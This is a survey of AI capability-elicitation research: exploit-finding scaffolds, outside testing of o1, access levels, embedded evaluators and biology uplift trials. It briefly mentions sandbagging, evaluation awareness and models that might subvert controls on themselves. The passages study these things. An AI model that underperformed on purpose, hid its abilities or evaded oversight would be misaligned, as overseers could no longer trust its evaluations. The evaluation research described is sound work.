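Three months after METR's experiment, two security researchers at Google found a much larger gap. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, a model received the source code of a small program and had to produce an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to reply at once in a fixed format, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta's researchers reported low scores and concluded that language models in their present state were not likely to disrupt attack or defence.

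Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought this set-up was unrealistically difficult, because finding flaws normally involves forming a guess, testing it and trying again. They built a scaffold called Naptime, modelled on how a human researcher works. The model could browse the code, do exact calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger. When it reported success, the software checked the result automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

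The results for the buffer-overflow tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Original prompt, one try | Original prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one try | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta originally reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as exploiting 5% of the flaws, but the figures are average scores that include half marks for partial solutions. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, the models found only partial solutions, even with 20 tries. These required only an input of the right length. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect average score within ten tries.

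Extra attempts explain little of this gain, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 with 20 attempts at the original prompt. Most of the gain must have come from the tools and the room to reason, although Glazunov and Brand did not test them separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, probably because the scaffold required a model to chain several tool calls without a mistake.

Some of the smaller models' apparent weakness came from the original prompt, which omitted that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence about this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

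A second group of tests, on more advanced memory errors, showed a less dramatic improvement. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 over 20 tries with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. Removing it lowered the score to 0.55. They had also added software that detects memory errors more reliably, which helped even without Naptime. Once both set-ups had this software and the easy crash was gone, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in a single try without Naptime and 0.32 with it. The difference was larger over 20 tries, with scores of 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. The widely cited jump on buffer overflows comes from the test whose original format had limited the model's performance most.

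Glazunov and Brand did not think their scores meant that models could do a security researcher's job. Every test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, while much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system.

The next case was o1-preview, a new kind of model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. According to the system card from OpenAI (2024), METR received an early version on August 26, 2024, and o1-preview itself on September 3, and finished testing on September 9, shortly before the model's release that month. In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It had trouble using tools and responding to the results of its actions, but it seemed better than those models at planning, giving advice and writing a piece of code in one go.

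METR changed the scaffold to suit these strengths, having o1-preview advise other models and the agent choose among several possible actions at each step. The agent then performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the gain was at least partly specific to o1-preview. Using an identical scaffold for every model can put some at a disadvantage, as HELM's identical prompts did to Claude.

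After this rise, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview or o1-mini could do. A little work had produced a large gain, and METR thought only a small share of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits. It thought more computation per answer or a small amount of fine-tuning would probably raise the score again.

In OpenAI's own tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks within 12 attempts, and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional-level tasks, the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI still rated the cybersecurity risk as low, but anyone who had tested only the near-final version would have underestimated the released model.

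Elicitation improved scores most where the set-up had stopped a model from using an ability it already had, which helps reconcile these results with METR's March experiment. METR's simplest scaffold already let GPT-4 run commands and see the output, and OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions. By contrast, CyberSecEval 2 had not let models use tools or reason, and the standard scaffold did not suit o1-preview. A developer therefore cannot measure the gap once and apply the same correction to every later model.

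### What Anthropic had missed

Developers also left out well-known techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its safety policy during the first year. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that, in some evaluations, "we may have been able to elicit slightly better model performance" with standard methods. Its examples are chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best one.

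In a fuller list of shortfalls, preserved by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic wrote more bluntly that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". It had also completed one round of testing three days late. In one area, its tests were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to cover a model's growth between rounds of testing.

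Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, because its models were still far enough below the thresholds. That argument is reasonable when the margin is large, but how large it needs to be depends on how much the missing techniques would have added. The announcement does not include scores from before and after a correction.

### Gains measured in computation

Evaluators can compare a missed technique with a safety buffer by expressing both in terms of training computation. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test when it answers immediately and 50% when it reasons step by step. If a model that answers immediately would need ten times the training computation to reach 50%, step-by-step reasoning has a compute-equivalent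 gain of ten on that test. In symbols, if S(C) is the score of a model trained with computation C without the technique, and T(C) is its score with the technique, the gain is the number g for which S(gC) = T(C).

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. A technique at the bottom of that range would use up most of a sixfold buffer, and one at the top would far exceed it. Anthropic's admissions about elicitation and about the buffer therefore compound each other when they apply to the same test.

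The range is a guide to scale but can't be used as a conversion rate, because each gain applies to a particular technique, test and size of model. Naptime greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Techniques can also overlap, so two that are each worth a factor of five may together be worth much less than a factor of 25. Some tools have no equivalent in training. For example, a web browser might let a model find out what happened this morning, which no amount of past training could do.

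METR had used a cruder version of the same idea when it compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training with the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. It noted a weakness that also applies to the finer measure. METR had designed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it had put equal effort into scaffolds for the older model, that model might have scored higher, which would have made the improvement between models look smaller and the effect of post-training look larger by comparison.

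### Scores that are too high

Testers who work hard on elicitation can also overestimate a model's abilities, usually because they tune an agent on the same tasks that produce its final score. Suppose a tester tries 20 scaffolds on 100 tasks, and each scaffold has an independent 30% chance of success on each task. Their scores will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100)). The best of the 20 will score about 39% on average, purely by luck. This 9-point increase is as large as the gain METR got from all its work on scaffolds, so it mattered that METR had not developed them on the tasks it used for scoring.

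Held-out tasks remove most of this error. METR tells testers to suspect overfitting if an agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, and then to try a less specialised agent to see whether the tuning has hurt performance. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task may be guessing, or the instructions may have two reasonable readings. An unexpectedly high score may mean that the model memorised the answer during training. METR wants specific evidence before testers exclude such a score, such as long passages copied from a published solution, because they could otherwise discard genuine successes. It also treats a total that falls significantly after testers drop or repeat runs as evidence that someone has gamed the evaluation.

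Some tailoring is fair, because a hacker could spend a week adapting a scaffold to one valuable target. But a scaffold that ranked first by luck will lose its advantage on the next target.

By 2025 AISI was trying to make these practices routine. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across the institute, where methods had been inconsistent and hard to transfer between models or tasks. Before an experiment, researchers now choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot. They keep test material from leaking into development and check whether practice and test tasks differ in ways that could distort the result. They also report techniques that failed, so colleagues don't repeat them.

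The rest of the protocol guards against scores that are too low. Researchers fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try the prompting methods that might help. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and a working group revises the less formal advice as the institute learns more.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. Some can write expert prompts, recognise a good answer and pay to run several copies of a model that criticise each other's work, while others can't do any of this. Testing at several levels of effort would give a range of results, each matching a type of attacker. AISI also sees promise in using today's most heavily elicited models to predict what later models will do with little elicitation, though it presents this as a subject for research, not an established method.

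### Under-elicitation in published studies

Developers and government institutes produce only a small part of the evidence about what AI can do. Most published tests come from academics, who often use older or cheaper models with little elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

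The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested model and the best one was growing by about four points a year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, or the estimated dates may have inflated the overall figure.

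Most of this gap concerns which model the researchers chose, while the evidence on elicitation is mainly about missing information. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on such models, and 2.2% of abstracts, reported which setting was used. Readers of the rest cannot tell whether a failure came from the model or the setting. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

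Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small omissions could add up with a test set-up in which nine features each let a model show 90% of its ability. If the losses are independent, the model shows only 39% overall (0.9^9). They acknowledge that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the example is not an estimate of the typical loss. They also cite METR for the claim that elicitation matters much more than the model version. METR's March 2024 experiment does not support so strong a claim, since post-training there mattered about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and scaffolding mattered less.

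Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models or settings, and they stress that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", so some of the reported failures might persist. The papers also cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not weapons or sabotage. They still affect how people judge danger, because a policymaker who reads that AI cannot plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program may not learn that the researchers used a small, outdated model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers used and how, and want journals to enforce it and funders to pay for access to newer models.

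## Outside testers before release, 2024 to 2026: time, access and preparation

Elicitation takes time, and outside testers have little of it before a release. They also depend on the developer for access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how AISI tried to work within these limits during its first year of testing. AISI saw outside tests as a snapshot of a model's abilities and a check on the developer's claims, and did not think anyone could yet certify a model as safe.

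AISI started with quick tests and did more only if those found something:

| Tier | Methods | When AISI uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant improvement over earlier models | One to two weeks |
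| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift trial | After a large jump in capability or a worrying Tier 2 result | Several weeks |

Tier 1 involves the least elicitation, yet a model that looks weak there may never reach the other tiers. Suppose Tier 1 flags 80% of the models that have some dangerous ability, and Tier 2 confirms 90% of those. Together, the two tiers would catch 72% of the models with a dangerous ability (0.8 × 0.9), however good Tier 3 is. AISI called the tiers a work in progress. It acknowledged that Tier 1 was not very accurate, and it did not know when a lower tier's results could substitute for a higher tier's.

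### Preparing before the model arrives

AISI saved time by preregistering its tests. Before it had access to a model, it designed the experiments, described the methods and drafted the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expected to make. Its research directors and outside advisers could then check the work before a launch date was close. Preregistration also makes it harder for testers to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. AISI left the final prompts and settings open, since testers can only work those out once they have access to the model.

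To interpret the scores, AISI compared each model with people or with other leading models. It chose experts or novices to match the threat model. It also had to decide how much time these participants would get, whether they could use the internet and how to keep them motivated. Comparing models raised the problem METR had encountered with GPT-3.5 Turbo, since testers with a deadline cannot tailor their elicitation to every older model.

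AISI learned more from open-ended questions than from multiple choice, but experts take a long time to grade the answers. It had a language model grade them using marking schemes written by experts, and calibrated the model's grades against scores from human experts. The schemes had to specify which parts of an answer were essential and which alternatives were acceptable. AISI also wanted tests to give partial credit, so that they would show a model's progress before it could complete a whole task.

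AISI asked developers for a helpful-only version of each model as well as the version they planned to release. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and hold regular technical discussions with the staff who knew the model best, covering elicitation methods and the developer's own results. These discussions could prevent the problem in ARC's audit of Anthropic's models, where secrecy probably weakened the elicitation. But AISI did not want to reveal its full methods, and it sought guarantees that developers would not log its tests.

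It also considered testing mostly on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the developer would release. This would give testers more time, but a proxy can make the released model look weaker than it is, as the near-final version of o1-preview did in OpenAI's hacking tests.

### The joint test of o1

AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested two models together in late 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the first, and the second was OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1.

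The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff tried it on a development set, adjusted the prompts and environments, and ran the full tests. They then went back to the development set to reduce the remaining faults and reran the full tests. They still warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
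|---|---|---|
| US hacking test (Cybench), best of ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks for a technical non-expert, best of ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| US machine-learning engineering score | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK machine-learning tasks | 2% | 2% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

o1 was clearly ahead only on Cybench, and even there the evidence was modest. Cybench has 40 tasks, and each score had a standard error of about eight points. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. However, o1 kept solving more tasks as attempts grew longer, after the other models had largely levelled off. Attempts ended at 100 messages, so the limit may have lowered o1's score more than the others'.

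The report gives o1's score on the UK's harder "apprentice" tasks as 46% in its overview and 36% in its results section. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46%. There were only 13 of these tasks, so each was worth almost eight points, and neither o1 figure supports a firm ranking.

US AISI tested o1 in biology using five categories of LAB-Bench. In the main results, o1 did worse than human experts on four, including reading scientific figures, and about as well as them on the fifth, reading tables from research papers. Both the figures and the tables were images, so testers cannot treat reading images as a single ability.

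The other biology results depended heavily on the set-up. With Python tools, o1 came close to expert performance on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, tools helped only slightly, but o1 matched the experts when US AISI took its most common answer from 20 attempts. When US AISI removed the answer choices from some of the sequence questions, scores generally fell. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA length of 379, but automatic grading gave them no more credit than answers that were far off.

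The institutes wrote that readers should not take their results as a sign of whether o1 was safe to release. They had spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, so more attempts or longer ones might have raised the scores. The error bars did not include the effect of changing the agent's design, and AISI had tried only one design in its hacking tests. Only two of AISI's hacking tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a government hacking team. AISI did not test social engineering or publish its biology results.

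The testing reasonably supports the claim that o1 performed broadly like public models on most of the published tests. It does not show how much o1 could do with better elicitation, and AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

### Why testing the final model is not enough

METR also worked with developers on these models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to January 31, 2025. Four weeks later, METR (2025) wrote that it considered another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, unlikely to pose large risks. It based this judgment mainly on its general understanding of what current models could do, and did not think its own tests or the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out all large-scale risks.

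One reason was that tests before a public release do not address the risks of using a model inside the company, where staff may already have been working with it for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

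METR began testing internal models in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning. This addressed the timing problem, but each company still decided what METR could see.

### Three levels of access

Testers and developers had no common way to describe how much access a test involved. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed one that treats access to the model, information about it and time separately. They combined these into three levels:

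| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning; use a helpful-only version; switch filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities of its possible answers | Also the methods behind internal tests and more detail on tools and settings | At least 20 business days |
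| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full test reports and transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Suppose a model fails questions about why a laboratory procedure with a harmless virus went wrong. With AL1, testers can repeat the questions on the helpful-only version and read its reasoning. If that version tries to answer and still fails, they can rule out refusals as the cause.

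With AL2, testers can fine-tune the model on similar problems. If it still does badly, they can conclude that this much training isn't enough. They can also look for correct answers that the model rarely gives. If the answer is a single word that the model gives a 2% probability, ten attempts would miss it about 82% of the time (0.98^10), but a tester who can see the probabilities would find it at once.

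With AL3, testers can look for signs that the model internally represents the right answer while giving a wrong one. If they find none, and training designed to bring out a hidden ability also fails, sandbagging becomes much less likely. They still can't rule out sandbagging completely, or the possibility that someone will later invent a better elicitation method.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could provide AL2 now. The case for AL3 is less certain because the evidence for inspecting a model's internals comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues found no example of outside evaluators trying it on a closed model.

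They matched the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access and under which 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. They acknowledge that the code can be read differently. In practice, testers often got much less time. AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's estimates, that is long enough to run the Tier 1 tests but barely long enough to check and report the results, and it leaves no time for the tailored elicitation in Tier 2.

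More access in one area only partly makes up for less in another. Seeing answer probabilities lets testers reach a precise result with fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But testers who have only three days can make little use of a large set of internal reports.

Developers have several reasons to limit access. A competitor could use answer probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and a leak about weaknesses in the safeguards would help other attackers. Evaluators who work with several companies might accidentally pass one company's knowledge to another. Developers also need staff to supervise the testing, and a long evaluation can delay a release or produce results for a version that has since changed.

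Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and appointing one person to coordinate the work. They base this largely on practice in other industries. These measures do more to protect secrets than to prevent delays, since developers can only give testers more time by starting the tests earlier or launching the model later.

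### Results with and without safeguards

Access to a helpful-only model also affects what testers can report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals, while results with them show how well those refusals work.

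Readers need results on both a model's capabilities and its refusals to judge how it can be released safely. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe to offer through a monitored service, but not to publish for anyone to download and modify. A weak model that refuses nothing may be safe to release for now, but its developer will need better safeguards for a stronger successor.

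Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with chemistry questions. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. If 60% were the highest acceptable score for chemistry knowledge, o1 might still be suitable for a restricted service, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first.

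The example is only rough, because it used just 39 dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about 20 of them and o1 with four to six. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from questions mild enough that the public versions almost never refused them.

One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If a model cannot cause serious harm even without safeguards, its refusal rate does not matter to the release decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will rely on the same safeguards for later, more dangerous models and should learn early whether they work. This is a good reason to run the second test, but it concerns future releases more than the current one. A developer that has to create a helpful-only model specially for testing also takes on the risk that someone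 might steal it.

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because developers offered no other versions. METR had broader access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication.

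### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

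METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. The company says that some of its safety information could help malicious people, and that details about computing and training are commercially sensitive. It lets evaluators see this material and publish their reasoning instead of releasing everything itself.

METR had less control over its earlier work. On October 20, it published a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions. They had agreed to the review before the new arrangement and saw only Anthropic's internal report.

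The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company's rules also cover on-site work in a secure area, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

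The testers' assignments are narrower than their employee-level access might suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both projects look mainly at how models behave and how well OpenAI would notice a problem, so they do not replace tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

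Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

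Critics question outside testers' independence as well as their access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from this work.

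METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it needs for its research, and an evaluator that depends on continued access has a reason to avoid angering the company. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not depend on the company they assess, either financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when the company provides the models, the equipment and the office.

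Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Outsiders will find it difficult to repeat a test if the evidence cannot leave the company.

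## Biology tests with images and with people, 2024 to 2026

In the first campaigns, testers mostly judged what models wrote about biology. But people working in a laboratory must also recognise what has happened in a dish or on an instrument, and do the work by hand. From 2024, testers used pictures of experiments to find out whether models could help with recognising results. To study help with the manual work, they watched people use models, at first on written tasks and later at a laboratory bench.

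### Pictures of experiments

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full Virology Capabilities Test, 172 of which need an image. Other accounts give the total as 322. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developer ran only the 107 text questions and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

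Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, partly because the test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include all the true ones and none of the false ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get a five-statement question entirely right about 22% of the time (0.74^5), compared with about 3% for someone who guesses (0.5^5). The paper also cites a 2025 result in which the leading reasoning model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

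Each image question in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines a photograph with text a novice might write when asking for help with identifying colonies in a Petri dish, dealing with contamination or interpreting test equipment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on these three sets of questions. For a long time models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 some models outperformed the experts for the first time.

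On troubleshooting questions without pictures, a model first outscored the experts a year earlier, in mid-2024. The best models later scored about 83%, compared with the experts' 44%. The tests with and without pictures used different questions, so the comparison between them is rough, but it suggests that models could explain how to fix many problems before they could recognise them in a photograph.

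This can mislead testers. Suppose a model can give good advice on 80% of problems but reads only 60% of the photographs correctly, and a misread photograph always leads to bad advice. The model will score 48% (0.6 × 0.8), close to the score of AISI's experts. A user who can describe the photograph in words will get good advice 80% of the time. If the next version reads 95% of the photographs correctly, its score will rise to 76%, even though its advice on correctly read photographs is no better.

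### How well models see in late 2026

Models still make this kind of mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The models had no tools and tried each prompt six times. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%).

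The 73% partly reflects how many prompts included images. Images accompanied 58% of them, so they would have produced most of the errors even if they were no harder than text. Still, prompts with images led to wrong answers at least about twice as often as prompts without them. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models misread ordinary pictures. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model put the same share at 72%, but no human annotators validated the labels. The exam didn't cover biology, though counting colonies or reading a dial needs similar skills.

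The prompts came in families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row:

| Model | All prompts, one try | Mathematics and symbol tasks, 16 in a row | Vision tasks, 16 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
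| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

The strict score matters in lab work because a novice may not learn that the model misread a photograph until the cells have died, days later. It can also change quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored twice as high on vision as Fable 5.1, so a test that found the older model unable to help with photographs would be weak evidence about the newer one.

Extra reasoning, one of the easiest forms of elicitation, barely helps with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its strict score on mathematics and symbol tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Running a model in an agent loop helps with some errors. In a comparison on 387 visual tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a loop reduced cases of misidentified objects or people from 181 to 147. It made almost no difference, from 102 cases to 101,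 when a model mistook things that overlap in a picture for things that line up in space.

Image tests can also overstate a model's visual ability. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy, and it warns that models can partly answer some questions in other benchmarks from the wording or background knowledge. Testers could therefore repeat each biology question with no picture, as well as with a written description in its place.

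People and models tend to fail at different things. The human volunteers who tried candidate questions for Kelly and colleagues did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol tasks, while the models did the opposite. A novice who can count colonies but doesn't know what the number means might therefore do well with a model that can interpret the number but counts poorly. Testing the model alone cannot measure how well the two would do together.

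### People at a screen

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They wrote answers to five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. The tasks came from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Anthropic's models in 2023. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

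On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the model did not save time. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain their larger gain as much as their skill does. The scores may also overstate the gain in completeness, because models write long answers while people using a search engine don't write down everything they find.

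OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024) argued that this might overstate the results. He made the same criticism of a study by the research organisation RAND, which tested only whether groups could plan an attack but concluded that language models did not increase the risk of one. OpenAI itself said its trial could detect only very large effects, which supports Walsh's criticism, because claiming "at most" a mild uplift requires ruling out a moderate one. The trial also gave participants no more than five hours and a model without browsing or data-analysis tools.

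Anthropic ran longer trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. They criticise earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time on as few as eight to ten people. A trial that small gives only a rough estimate, but a large gain can still be a good reason for caution, because leaving out needed safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones.

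By 2025, the effects of models on written tasks were easier to see. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored feasibility out of ten, and a score below five meant the protocol was missing an essential component. AISI checked the scale by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory.

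Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave people more time and a choice of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer task each, with or without the models. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

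The roughly fourfold gain mentioned at the start comes from this study and is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2% without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

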